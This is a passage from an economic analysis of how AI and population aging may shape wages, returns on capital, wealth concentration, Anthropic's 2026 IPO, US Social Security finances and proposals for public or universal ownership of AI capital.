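| US wages | 29 | 35 | 70 | 96 |
| Chinese wages | 37 | 20 | 68 | 64 |
| World wages | 204 | 160 | 490 | 439 |

In 2050, AI raises American wages by about a fifth because output nearly doubles, even though workers receive a much smaller share of it. World wages are about a fifth lower because investors move capital to the United States, where labor is expensive and the new technology saves the most money, leaving workers elsewhere with less equipment. China waits until 2042 to adopt the technology because its labor is cheap. Sub-Saharan Africa never adopts it this century, and its output in 2100 is 23 percent lower than it would be with ordinary automation.

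World output is only 2 percent higher in 2050, because AI at first moves investment around, but it is 23 percent higher by 2100. People in the model know the future perfectly, so Americans spend some of their gains in advance, as Chow and colleagues would predict, which helps raise the return. If people did not see AI coming, they would save more in those years, and the return would probably rise less.

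The very low returns without transformative AI come largely from Asian saving. Benzell and colleagues argue that heavy saving in China and its neighbors keeps capital accumulating despite rising taxes on the young. In 2017 the average person in China owned about $48,000 of private wealth and the average American about $199,000. They project that by 2100, with ordinary automation, the Chinese would own about $1.65 million each and Americans about $710,000. A third of Chinese wealth would be abroad, and foreigners would own more than half of the capital in the United States. This is a very strong prediction because China's saving habits could change within a generation, although the model allows for a gradual shift toward those of rich countries.

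If this prediction were right, millions of Chinese savers would own a large part of the world's machines, which would complicate the fear that a few American families will own everything. Most of these savers would be older people who had earned wages before AI arrived. The model is also poorly suited to testing that fear, because it fixes the capital share in advance, regardless of how much capital people accumulate. This amounts to an elasticity of substitution of 1, while Trammell and Patel's forecast requires an elasticity above 1.

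### Who can afford to buy the robots

In *How demography shapes the macroeconomic returns to automation*, Kuncz, Németh and Szabó-Bakos (2026) simulate the economies of South Korea, Australia, Italy, Hungary and Türkiye up to 2075. They assume that robots can fully replace workers without a degree and make workers with a degree more productive. In the model, workers without a degree initially spend everything they earn, so graduates have to pay for the robots.

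Aging increases the number of robots in all five countries, but the growth slows as the number of graduates declines. South Korea has the advantage because 54.5 percent of its adults have a degree, compared with 21.6 percent in Italy. Robots also partly replace ordinary capital, so a country can have many more robots without having much more capital in total. Output per person still falls in South Korea, Australia and Italy. It rises for a time in Türkiye and Hungary, where robots can replace more of the workforce and people initially consume little.

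In a simulation by Kuncz and colleagues, income from capital grows relative to income from work, while the pay gap between graduates and other workers narrows, even though robots compete only with workers without degrees. They attribute the narrowing to falling demand in an aging society, which reduces graduates' pay most. Training more graduates speeds up robot purchases, but it improves growth only in Australia, and only for about ten years.

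This model cannot show whether aging lowers returns in the long run, because its households live forever and are patient enough to keep saving until the return is about 2 percent, whatever happens to the population. The model also reverses the usual life-cycle pattern, since working-age households own all the capital while retired people own nothing and live on pensions.

Two of the numbers also look wrong for the purpose. Robots and other capital lose only 1 percent of their value a year, so a robot would keep half its value after 69 years. If robots wore out ten times as fast, which would still be much slower than Albrecht's AI chips, graduates would have to save far more just to replace them. And in the Italian version, graduates earn 6 percent of output. They are a fifth of the workforce and earn 54 percent more than everyone else, so they would normally receive more than 20 percent.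 The idea that investment in robots depends on savers who can pay for them is still useful, because the saving problem that worried Sachs and Kotlikoff could first appear as a shortage of well-paid workers.

### Evidence that could decide it

Birth rates could help separate the effects of aging and AI, as they did for aging and robots. Researchers could track AI investment and the pay of exposed workers in regions that had few births around 2000 and in regions that had many. If AI mostly fills labor shortages, pay should hold up in the regions with few young workers and fall in the others. If AI displaces workers wherever firms adopt it, pay should fall in both. The comparison would have to account for young people moving to places with better jobs.

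Direct estimates of how easily firms can replace people with AI would resolve more of the uncertainty than any other evidence. The three models assume elasticities of substitution of 2, 1 and infinity, the last for workers without a degree, and whether wages rise or fall depends on this choice. Researchers could estimate the elasticity by checking whether, after a large cut in the price of AI services, the firms that gain most from it hire fewer people for the same output.

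Resolving the dispute about old people's wealth requires records that follow the same people from retirement to death, including what they spend on care and what they give away before they die. If large balances at 80 turn out to come mostly from a strong stock market, a long fall in share prices would leave much less wealth for each worker to inherit or use.

Bond yields are a poor measure of the return on capital because they also reflect how much investors will pay for safety. Firms' profits relative to the value of their capital would be a better measure. Wabenga Yango's result that the return on AI capital rises five times as much as the general interest rate suggests looking at different assets separately. A retired couple with government bonds could see their income stagnate while the owners of data centers earned very high returns.

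The most direct test of the forecast by Benzell and colleagues would be how money flows between countries. If they are right, savings from aging Asian countries should keep moving into American machines and software, and countries that adopt AI late should see less investment and slower wage growth. If Kuncz and colleagues are right about who pays for robots, automation should slow first in aging countries with few graduates, even where foreign investors could earn a good return.

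## Whether the rich will keep saving more and earning more

Trammell and Patel's forecast that a few families will own nearly everything depends on some families earning higher returns or saving more than others for generations. Researchers have measured both differences, most precisely in Norway and Sweden, where the authorities have kept detailed records of what each person owns.

### What counts as saving

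Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes found in 2004 that Americans with higher lifetime incomes save a larger fraction of what they earn. They used lifetime income because ranking people by a single year's income can make the rich look thriftier than they are. For example, a salesperson who gets one large bonus would rank higher that year and probably save much of the bonus.

In a 2016 study, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman ranked Americans by wealth instead. They estimated how much each wealth group owned every year, subtracted the part of the change that came from rising asset prices, and counted the rest as saving. They estimated that from 2001 to 2012 the richest 1 percent saved 35 to 38 percent of their income and the rest of the top tenth saved 7 to 15 percent, as Van Langenhove (2025) reports in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*.

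American tax returns show the income people get from wealth but not the wealth itself, so Saez and Zucman had to infer wealth from income. If a family receives $60,000 in interest and the average yield is 3 percent, it seems to own $2 million. If it earns 6 percent, it owns only $1 million. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, in *Heterogeneity in Returns to Wealth and the Measurement of Wealth Inequality*, checked the method against Norwegian records that show both income and wealth. They found that it can misstate both the level and the trend of inequality when returns differ between people.

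The members of each wealth group also change. Suppose family A's fortune falls from $100 million to $80 million while family B's rises from $90 million to $110 million. The richest family's fortune appears to have grown 10 percent, from $100 million to $110 million, although neither family's fortune grew by 10 percent.

Van Langenhove avoids this problem with a survey that followed the same American households from 2001 to 2021. He traces each group's current members back in time and finds that the older method understates saving by about 75 percent for the top tenth and by more than 200 percent in the middle, so it exaggerates the gap between them. By his measure, the top tenth saves 53 percent of everything it receives after tax, including capital gains and inheritances. But this approach selects families by where they ended up. In the example, it would pick family B, which gained 22 percent.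 A researcher who wanted to know whether today's rich are getting further ahead would have to start with family A, which lost 20 percent.

### Saving by holding on

Capital gains, which are increases in the price of assets people already own, explain much of the disagreement. *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2019) uses Norwegian tax, shareholder and housing records for 2005 to 2015 to calculate saving in two ways. Net saving is income, excluding capital gains, minus spending. Gross saving is the total change in a household's wealth, including capital gains.

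Among Norwegians with positive wealth, the net saving rate, which excludes capital gains, is about 7 percent almost regardless of how much they own. The gross rate, which includes capital gains, rises from around zero for households with no wealth to 35 percent for the richest 1 percent. The rich mostly own shares and houses whose prices keep rising, and they don't sell them to pay for more spending. Fagereng, Holm and colleagues call this "saving by holding." In their example, two people each earn $100,000 and save 10 percent of it, but one owns nothing while the other owns $1 million in assets that gain 2 percent. The second person's wealth rises by $30,000 on a total income of $120,000, a gross saving rate of 25 percent.

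The pattern holds among people of similar age and income, and for financial assets as well as housing. Standard models cannot easily explain it, because in those models a household that expects its assets to keep rising in value spends some of the gain in advance.

American data look similar. In Van Langenhove's survey, capital gains make up more than 80 percent of the top tenth's saving, while gains and inheritances together make up 40 to 60 percent of saving in the middle. Inheritance plays a small part in the yearly figures, since only about 15 percent of the top tenth receive a gift or bequest in a given period. The survey includes too few very rich people to support conclusions about the top 1 percent.

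*Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025) compares Americans' wealth with their total lifetime earnings. The ratio of wealth to earnings is clearly higher only in the top one or two tenths of lifetime earners. Excluding unrealized gains narrows the gap, but the top tenth still has a noticeably higher ratio. Counting future Social Security payments as wealth raises the ratio most in the bottom half. Wealth also comes from inheritances and from realized gains that people reinvested, so even without unrealized gains, the ratio probably overstates how much more the top tenth saves out of income.

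Whether capital gains should count as saving depends on where they come from. If a company worth $100 earns $8 and uses it to build a new plant, its shares rise to about $108. The shareholder's net saving is zero because she bought no new shares. If the company had paid out the $8 and she had bought new shares with it, her net saving would have been $8, and she would own the same amount of productive capital. AI companies reinvest most of what they earn, so leaving out capital gains would miss most of their owners' saving. But if share prices rise only because investors accept lower returns, owners become wealthier without owning any more productive capital. Fagereng, Holm and colleagues think price increases of this kind may explain part of the Norwegian pattern.

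### Why smaller fortunes grow faster while people have wages

Wealth can grow at different rates even when everyone has the same net saving rate. Suppose everyone saves 7 percent of ordinary income and keeps all capital gains, and that assets pay 2 percent a year in income and rise 4 percent in price. A family with $10 million and no wages adds $414,000, so its wealth grows by 4.1 percent. A worker with $100,000 and a $60,000 wage adds $8,340, so her wealth grows by 8.3 percent.

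Using Swedish records, Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2018) found that saving from wages, as a share of existing wealth, is on average smaller for richer people, which helps narrow the wealth gap. In the United States, Van Langenhove finds that total saving as a share of wealth is at least about as high for the top tenth as for the middle. Wages may therefore already do less to close the gap in the United States than in Sweden.

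If the worker in the example lost her wage and kept the same saving rule, her wealth would also grow by 4.1 percent, and the ratio between the two fortunes would stay the same. But she would have to live on less than $1,900 a year. If she spent $20,000 instead, her wealth would shrink by $14,000 in the first year. Piketty thinks the rich save more because necessities take up less of their income. Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, since saving rates keep rising even among people far too rich for necessities to matter. Without wages, though, Piketty's explanation would apply to most families, because nearly all of them would have to sell assets to eat.

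### How far returns differ

Bach and colleagues also found that differences in returns, much more than differences in saving, drove the recent rise in top wealth shares in Sweden. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, give the most detailed evidence on differences in returns. They followed all Norwegian taxpayers from 2004 to 2015 and calculated each person's yearly return by dividing the income and gains from their wealth by what the person owned.

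The average return on net worth was 3.8 percent after inflation, weighting people by their wealth. Returns rose with wealth, fastest at the very top. Someone at the 90th percentile of net worth earned a return about 18 percentage points higher than someone at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax.

Much of that gap comes from debt. For example, a household with a $300,000 house that returns 3 percent and a $290,000 mortgage at 4 percent earns $9,000 and pays $11,600 in interest. It loses $2,600 on a net worth of $10,000, a return of −26 percent. Trammell and Patel's argument depends on the very rich earning higher returns than the merely comfortable, and comparing the 10th and 90th percentiles provides little evidence about that.

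Some people earn higher returns than others year after year. A few good years could be luck, so Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues estimated how much of each person's return stayed the same from year to year after allowing for wealth, types of assets and exposure to market risk. This lasting component has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across people. Someone one standard deviation above average who reinvested everything would double her wealth relative to the average person's every 14 years. The differences are largest for private businesses, but they appear even in insured bank deposits. Nobody earns extra there for taking risks, but some people leave their money in accounts that pay less.

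The Swedish study attributes most of the link between wealth and returns to the rich taking more risk, while the Norwegian one finds that risk is important but does not fully explain it. The difference matters for the concentration of wealth because owners who earn more by taking risks will sometimes lose heavily, which brings new families to the top, while those who earn more through better information or access can pull ahead without that danger.

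Children of people with high returns also tend to earn high returns, even compared with others of similar wealth or education, but the children of those with the highest returns fall back toward the average. Some people also become rich through business. Among Norwegians who started in the poorest tenth, 21 percent of business owners reached the richest tenth within 11 years, compared with 7 percent of everyone else. (Many of these business owners had large debts and large assets, so they were not poor in the ordinary sense.) Eleven years of data are too few to show whether a gap would last a century, but the children's move toward the average counts against a permanent elite.

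### A cost that keeps small savers out

Gaps in returns could widen as wages fall if investing well takes money or time. In a March 2026 draft, the finance economists Philip Bond and Lukas Kremens model an economy in which barriers to investing split people into capitalists and workers as automation nears completion.

A simple example, separate from their model, shows how a barrier could do this. Suppose a bank account pays 2 percent, a better investment pays 8 percent, and using the better one costs $3,000 a year in fees and effort. The switch is worth making only for someone with more than $50,000, because the extra 6 percent then covers the cost. If automation raises the better return to 14 percent, $25,000 is enough. A worker who saves a sixth of her pay in the bank needs this long to get there:

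| Yearly wage | Better investment pays 8% | Better investment pays 14% |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| $30,000 | 9 years | 5 years |
| $10,000 | 24 years | 13 years |
| Nothing | Never | Never |

At first the higher return can make up for a lower wage. A worker whose pay halves while the return rises to 14 percent still becomes an investor after five years. As the wage approaches zero, the time it takes to become an investor grows without limit, and people who aren't already investors remain workers or live on what others give them.

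The split depends on the cost staying fixed. If part of the cost is the worker's own time, that part falls with her wage. For shares in listed companies, the cost is already close to zero, since an index fund charges a few dollars a year on a balance of $10,000. Barriers remain high for investing in private companies, because American rules have long reserved most private share sales for people who earn at least $200,000 a year or have $1 million in wealth besides their home.

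### Private firms, houses and retirement accounts

Trammell and Patel report that privately held firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. They think the main reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology and know-how, which outsiders struggle to assess and which can lose value if the company describes them publicly. Large investors can afford to investigate such a firm, so they will pay more for it than the public would.

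The figure is a rough measure of what ordinary savers miss. It is the value of closely held firms divided by the assets of all nonfinancial corporations, so it includes family-owned factories and car dealerships along with AI startups, and it rises when investors value private firms more highly. Index funds also own some private AI indirectly, because Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic years before it sold shares to the public.

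Poorer households hold much of their wealth in modest houses, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little value from AI. The price of such a house comes mostly from the building, which wears out, and from being near other people, which may matter less once work matters less. The median American house costs about as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which they expect might one day hold solar panels or robot factories. Falling wages would probably hurt house prices more directly, because the usual buyer of a modest house is another worker with a mortgage.

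Still, many families with little other wealth have gained from owning a house. A family that puts $30,000 down on a $300,000 house triples its stake if the price rises by 20 percent. The wealth of the poorer half of American households rose from $330 billion in 2010 to $4.25 trillion in 2025, according to *Get used to the K-shaped economy* (Pringle, 2026). The 2010 figure was unusually low because the housing crash had just wiped out many owners' stakes. Over the same period, the richest 0.1 percent gained $18 trillion, more than four times as much as the poorer half.

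Retirement accounts give ordinary workers more exposure to AI than houses do. Most of these accounts hold funds that buy every company in an index in proportion to its value, so the most money goes to the largest companies. Lee (2026), in *Your 401(k) Is Propping Up the AI Bubble*, argues that about a dozen large technology firms now dominate the S&P 500 and that Americans' retirement savings are disproportionately tied to them. She thinks this makes it politically hard to regulate the firms in ways that would lower their share prices.

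For a typical saver the amounts are modest. If the dozen firms make up 40 percent of the index, a worker who has the median balance of $106,000 and keeps 70 percent of it in an index fund owns about $30,000 of their stock. If their shares doubled, she would gain half a year's pay, which would not replace the income from a lost career. According to Pringle, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics estimates that AI has raised American household wealth by more than 7 percent, mostly for people with high incomes.

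### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on November 19, 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The sale is a useful test of who gets to own a leading AI company and when.

Before Anthropic's public offering, its owners were mainly founders, employees, early investors and other companies. Marketplace's *Who will score big from Anthropic's IPO?* (2026) predicted that early employees and early investors would do best, because they had held their shares during the fastest growth. A funding round in September 2025 valued Anthropic at $183 billion, and the offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, roughly eight times as much. The gain per share was smaller because the company issued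 new shares in between. Anthropic's offering site reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. A worker with an ordinary retirement account could share in that year's growth only indirectly, through listed companies that had invested in Anthropic, such as Google and Amazon.

The public offering covered only about 5 percent of Anthropic's shares. The earlier price range of $70 to $78 implied a value of $1.26 to $1.41 trillion, according to Parry (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, so the company has about 18 billion shares. In October, Anthropic was considering setting aside up to a fifth of the offering for individual investors, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*. Even the full fifth would have been about 1 percent of the company, or some $120 of stock for each American household.

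*Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that investors had ordered several times the shares available, that the founders were selling $1.75 billion of their own, and that Europeans could also buy. When orders exceed supply, the banks running the sale decide who gets shares at the offer price, and everyone else has to buy later from someone who did. Large suppliers had a surer way to get shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock and Broadcom about $1 billion.

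Investors who bought at the $83 offer price gained 17 percent on the first day. The shares fell below $83 within a week, as Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune, so someone who missed the offering could have paid less than those who got in. By December 4 the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price.

Index funds generally buy a newly public company's shares when the firm that compiles their index adds the company, at that day's market price, rather than in the offering itself. Indexes of the whole market often add a very large company within weeks, while the S&P 500 has traditionally required a year of trading and a record of profits. Most indexes also count only shares that trade freely. If only the shares sold in the public offering counted, a fund covering a $70 trillion market would have put about 0.14 percent of its money into Anthropic at the first day's closing price. For a worker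 with $106,000 in the fund, that is about $140. As insiders become free to sell, Anthropic's share of the fund could rise toward 2.5 percent, or about $2,650 for that worker.

The case supports Trammell and Patel on timing, since most of the growth so far went to people who owned shares before the public could. It counts against their suggestion that such firms may stop going public. They reason that companies list to reach a larger pool of money, which will matter less if a few people own nearly everything. That pool still matters a great deal today. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and the accompanying private sale. And xAI, their example of a company that a 401(k) could not buy, has since become part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026.

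Anthropic's IPO let savers own a company whose business is almost entirely AI. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*, presents it as the first chance for individuals to own frontier AI, but anyone could already buy shares in Google's parent company. If Anthropic's value grows as much again, savers who bought in late will share in that growth.

### What AI advice could change

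Rich savers earn higher returns partly because good advice costs them a smaller share of their wealth. An adviser who charges $5,000 a year takes 5 percent of a $100,000 portfolio and 0.05 percent of a $10 million one. If an AI gave the same advice for $50, the small saver would pay 0.05 percent too. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to their ability to pay for better managers and reach more kinds of investment.

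Trammell and Patel expect individual investing talent to stop mattering once AI makes the decisions. But they think a larger budget might still buy better advice, at least for a while. A fund that spends millions of dollars on computing could find opportunities that a $50 adviser misses. The advantage should shrink if many such funds compete for the same opportunities.

The Norwegian results suggest that cheap advice would help most with insured deposits that pay too little, an easy mistake to correct since an AI could move the money in seconds. A saver with $20,000 in an account paying 0.5 percent would gain $700 a year by moving it to one paying 4 percent. But the lasting differences in returns are largest in private businesses, where an adviser can't supply an invitation to invest or the talent to run the firm.

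Advice can't remove the need for emergency savings either. A worker who may lose her job next year is right to keep her savings somewhere safe, but she will earn a lower return than a rich family that can wait out a crash. For the median family under 35, with $33,000, even a return 3 percentage points higher would add only about $1,000 a year. Cheap advice would probably narrow the gap between careful and careless savers more than the gap between rich and poor ones.

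### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

Norway's wealth tax requires people to report what they own every year, and the United States has no comparable record because it has no wealth tax. Researchers could build a nearly similar record by linking American tax returns to yearly balances from banks, brokers and retirement plans, along with regular valuations of private firms. They would then need to rank families by their starting wealth, follow them and their children for decades, and separate gains due to reinvested profits from those due only to higher share prices.

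Trammell and Patel's case would be much stronger if the richest families, and then their children, kept earning after-tax returns 2 percentage points higher than those of comfortable families, without taking more risk. If the gap mostly disappeared by the second generation, as the Norwegian evidence hints, fortunes would keep changing hands for as long as new people could still build them.

The effect of AI advice is easier to test. A large retirement plan could offer an AI adviser to a random half of its members and compare the two halves' contributions, fees and returns over several years. To study access to AI shares, researchers could use records from the banks that run large share offerings by AI companies, which show which customers received shares at the offer price. Matching those records to customers' wealth would show how much of each offering went to people who were not already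 rich.

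## What happens to public pensions, and whether policy can spread ownership

A worker who owns few shares can still expect a public pension, but most governments pay for these by taxing other people's wages. If AI cut wages across the economy, she could save less and also receive a smaller pension. Governments would then have to find another source of retirement income, or give people some of the capital that had replaced their work.

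### How lower wages reach pensioners

A pay-as-you-go pension is in balance when

tax rate × wage bill = average pension × number of pensioners

The wage bill is the total pay of all workers. In the earlier example, two workers, each earning $60,000, support each retired person, so the wage bill is $120,000 per pensioner and a 10 percent tax pays a pension of $12,000. If the wage bill falls by a fifth, to $96,000, the same tax pays only $9,600. The government can keep the pension at $12,000 by raising the tax to 12.5 percent, or split the loss by raising the tax to 11.25 percent and cutting the pension to $10,800.

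The burden on workers depends on why the wage bill fell. If everyone's pay drops from $60,000 to $48,000, a 12.5 percent tax leaves each worker $42,000, compared with $54,000 before. If a fifth of workers lose their jobs and the rest still earn $60,000, the same tax leaves those with jobs $52,500, while the others earn no wages.

Social Security would adjust slowly to lower pay and hardly at all to lost jobs. It ties a person's first pension to average wages and then raises it with prices, so lower average pay would reduce pensions only for new retirees. Job losses that left average pay unchanged would not cause this reduction, although people who had spent years out of work would get smaller pensions because they had earned less.

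A pay-as-you-go pension also lacks the protection that shares offer. The worker in the example pays in $240,000 over her career and expects the same amount back. If the wage bill falls by a fifth just as she retires, and the tax stays at 10 percent, she gets $192,000. Someone who retired with $240,000 in shares would probably gain from the same event.

### Social Security before any AI shock

Social Security already spends more than it collects. In 2025 it spent $1,609 billion and took in $1,449 billion, according to the *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (Social Security Trustees, 2026). It covered the gap from a reserve of government bonds, which stood at $2,561 billion at the end of the year, about a year and a half of spending. The trustees expect the part of the reserve that backs retirement pensions to run out in 2032. Unless Congress acts, taxes would then cover 78 percent of promised pensions.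 *Social Security benefits could be cut 22% in 2032* (Tronco, 2026) reports that one way to avoid the cut would be to raise payroll taxes, the taxes on wages that fund the program, by 40 percent.

For 2026, the Social Security Trustees expect costs of 15.4 percent of taxable pay and non-interest income of 12.9 percent. Their forecasts assume that average earnings keep growing, and faster than they assumed a year ago. If taxable pay instead fell by a fifth and pensions stayed the same, costs would rise to 19.2 percent of taxable pay, and income would cover about two thirds of them, compared with 84 percent now.

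Pay subject to Social Security payroll tax fell from about 41 percent of GDP in 1983 to 34 percent in 2025, partly because more income now comes from businesses and investments. High earners' pay has also grown fastest, and earnings above a yearly limit, $184,500 in 2026, are exempt from the tax. These findings come from AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, and are reported in *Higher payroll taxes could keep Social Security safe until 2059* (Blake, 2026). AARP estimates that if the share had stayed at 41 percent, Social Security could have paid full pensions until 2059.

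Aging affects public pension finances in the same way as falling wages. The United States had 3.4 workers per beneficiary in 2000, and AARP expects 2.4 in 2030. If pay per worker stayed the same, that decline would strain the system as much as a 29 percent fall in total wages. Although the decline is spread over 30 years and wages have risen, the country has still not closed the funding gap.

Social Security taxes only earnings, which labor-displacing AI would shrink. Congress could close about two thirds of the program's long-run funding gap by taxing earnings above the current limit too, without raising pensions in return, but this would help little if AI moved income to owners of capital. The country can afford the pensions, which cost 5.3 percent of GDP in 2026 and would peak at about 6.9 percent in the 2080s. If AI raised output, they would take a smaller share.

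### How much of an AI boom would reach the budget

Governments could pay pensions out of general taxes, and an AI boom might increase that revenue. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate by how much. They add four AI scenarios to the official US forecast, in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 30 years.

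| Scenario | Extra yearly productivity growth | Fewer workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years, relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth by income | 49 points lower |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The top fifth by income | 49 points lower |
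| Capital takes all the gains | 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49 points lower |

Debt ends up higher than today's in all four scenarios, and much of the improvement occurs because people who rely on the government fall behind everyone else. In the scenario where everyone gains, 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from higher revenue. Existing pensions, for example, rise with prices, so retirees fall further behind workers as real wages grow. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would allow this for 30 years.

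Rising inequality helps the federal budget because richer people pay higher tax rates. The top fifth of households pay 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, compared with an average of 20.6 percent across all households. But Social Security would gain little, because much of the extra pay would be above the limit on earnings subject to Social Security tax.

In the scenario where capital takes all the gains, output after 30 years is 35 percent higher than forecast, compared with 16 percent in the other three. Yet debt falls no further than in the inequality scenario, because owners pay a lower tax rate. Dynan and colleagues estimate that taxes take about 10 percent of the income from new investments that earn an ordinary return, and 28 percent of the income from existing assets and unusually high profits. They average the two and allow for evasion, which gives 15 percent. If workers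 in the top fifth shared in the gains, the rate would be 25.9 percent, and debt would end up 94 points below the forecast and below today's level.

In this scenario, people who kept their jobs would earn no more than they would have without AI, and people who lost their jobs would earn less. Labor and capital would nearly swap their usual shares of income. This is still a mild case for pensions, because with 6 percent fewer workers on unchanged pay, a 10 percent pension tax would have to rise only to about 10.6 percent. Under full automation, wages could become such a small part of the economy that no tax on them would give retired people a reasonable share of output.

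Near-term estimates also suggest a modest gain. The Budget Lab at Yale calculated that rapid AI growth with a falling labor share would bring in an extra $216 billion in 2030, about a tenth of that year's forecast deficit, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) are more optimistic about growth. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, they estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the yearly deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent by 2036. But they think side effects of AI could cancel more than half of that improvement. Bove (2026) writes in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* that this would leave $1 trillion or less of a $2.2 trillion gain.

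Among the side effects Bove lists, better medicine could add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036, and about 6 million fewer people could be working. More income would come from lightly taxed capital, higher interest rates would add about $60 billion to the cost of the debt, and an arms race would add $350 billion to defense spending over ten years. Interest and defense are small next to the $2.2 trillion loss, so most of it has to come from longer lives, fewer workers and the shift to lightly taxed capital income. Longer lives and fewer workers would also hurt a pay-as-you-go pension by adding pensioners and shrinking the wages that fund it.

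### Owning shares instead of taxing them

Governments could also own some of the capital on the public's behalf, or give it to people directly. A tax on company profits already works a little like a public shareholding, since the government receives a fraction of what owners earn. Dynan and colleagues think owning shares has advantages over taxing profits. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax, but giving up shares would be harder. Companies also want to reward their shareholders, whereas they try to reduce their taxes. Finally, people may be more likely to see dividends than tax revenue as their own money.

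Norway and Alaska have both turned oil money into public investment funds. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, put Norway's fund at $1.8 trillion. The Norwegian government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, or about $9,600 per person. The money goes into the national budget, so Norwegians receive it as public services and pensions. Alaska sends residents a yearly payment from its fund's earnings ($1,000 in 2025). In both places, managers vote the shares and residents cannot sell a stake. Both governments could raise the money by taxing or selling oil, without taking much from anyone's wages.

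Australia and Singapore built large funds without oil by requiring employers or workers to pay into retirement accounts. Australia's accounts hold nearly $4.2 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. Berggruen and Gardels consider Australia's system perhaps the best model, but the contributions come out of pay, so the method would fail just when AI had cut wages. They recognize this problem and look for other sources of money, such as a 1 percent tax on what technology companies earn in California from activities that depend on users' data. Based on 2021 figures, the tax would have raised $434 million a year, or about $11 per Californian.

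Accounts for children do not depend on the child's wages, but they can depend heavily on the parents'. Under a 2025 US law, the government deposits $1,000 in a "Trump Account" for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into funds that hold American shares, and the child can take control of it at 18. At 5 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by age 18. Families can add up to $5,000 a year. A child whose family did so every year would have about $143,000, nearly 60 times as much as a child with only the government's deposit. The accounts could therefore widen the wealth gap between children, even though each child would own some shares.

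Universal basic capital would give everyone an equal stake. Dynan and colleagues describe two ways to do it. The government could give each young adult shares in an index fund that she could sell, which would give her control but also let her lose everything. Alternatively, it could give her claims on a public fund that she could not sell or borrow against and that would become a lifetime income in old age. This would protect her, but she might not feel that she owned anything.

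The payments would be small at first. If the public owned a tenth of a $70 trillion stock market, each of 340 million Americans would have a stake of about $20,600 and, at a 4 percent payout, receive about $820 a year. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a universal basic income of $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost over $5 trillion a year. A fund paying out 4 percent would need about $127 trillion to cover that, almost three quarters of everything American households own. If capital returned 12.5 percent and the fund paid all of it out, about $41 trillion would be enough. Universal basic capital could therefore replace wages only in an economy where wages had already become unimportant.

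Some proposals focus on AI companies. A US Senate bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would require certain firms to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a public fund under a seven-member commission. The government would get votes and board seats, and the fund would make payments to the public as it grew. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge such a law as unconstitutional. Half of Anthropic, at its offer price, would be worth about $2,200 per American. If the covered firms were together worth $10 trillion, half would be worth about $14,700 per American, and a 4 percent annual payout would give each person about $590 a year.

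Other government stakes have different aims. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support domestic AI companies and rely less on foreign ones. At about £7 per resident, the fund is too small to noticeably affect anyone's retirement.

| Arrangement | Who holds the shares | Who votes them | Can a person sell her stake? | What it pays per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | The state | Fund managers | No | About $9,600 a year in public spending |
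| Alaska's fund | The state | Fund managers | No | $1,000 in 2025 |
| Trump Account | The child | Fund managers | Yes, from 18 | About $2,400, once, from the government's deposit |
| Universal basic capital, with a tenth of US shares | A public fund or each person | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | About $820 a year |
| Half of AI firms worth $10 trillion | A public fund | The government | No | About $590 a year |

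Almost none of these arrangements gives ordinary people a vote. In ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, Delilah Rothenberg objects that public funds leave power concentrated and households dependent on modest payouts. Rothenberg, who runs a nonprofit that promotes shared ownership, proposes a trust for drivers who lose work to self-driving cars. Operators would pay 15 percent of fares into the trust as a condition of their permits, and the drivers would govern it. Part of the money would support drivers' current incomes, and the rest would buy them stakes in the operators and in a wider mix of investments.

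A trust like this would give displaced workers a real say, but only in industries where a city controls the permits. An accountant who lost her job to software would have no similar claim. If a government held half the votes in every AI company, one administration could use them for its own ends. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a fund could be a passive investor, though they note that the rules keeping it passive could weaken over time.

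### Which policies hold up as AI improves

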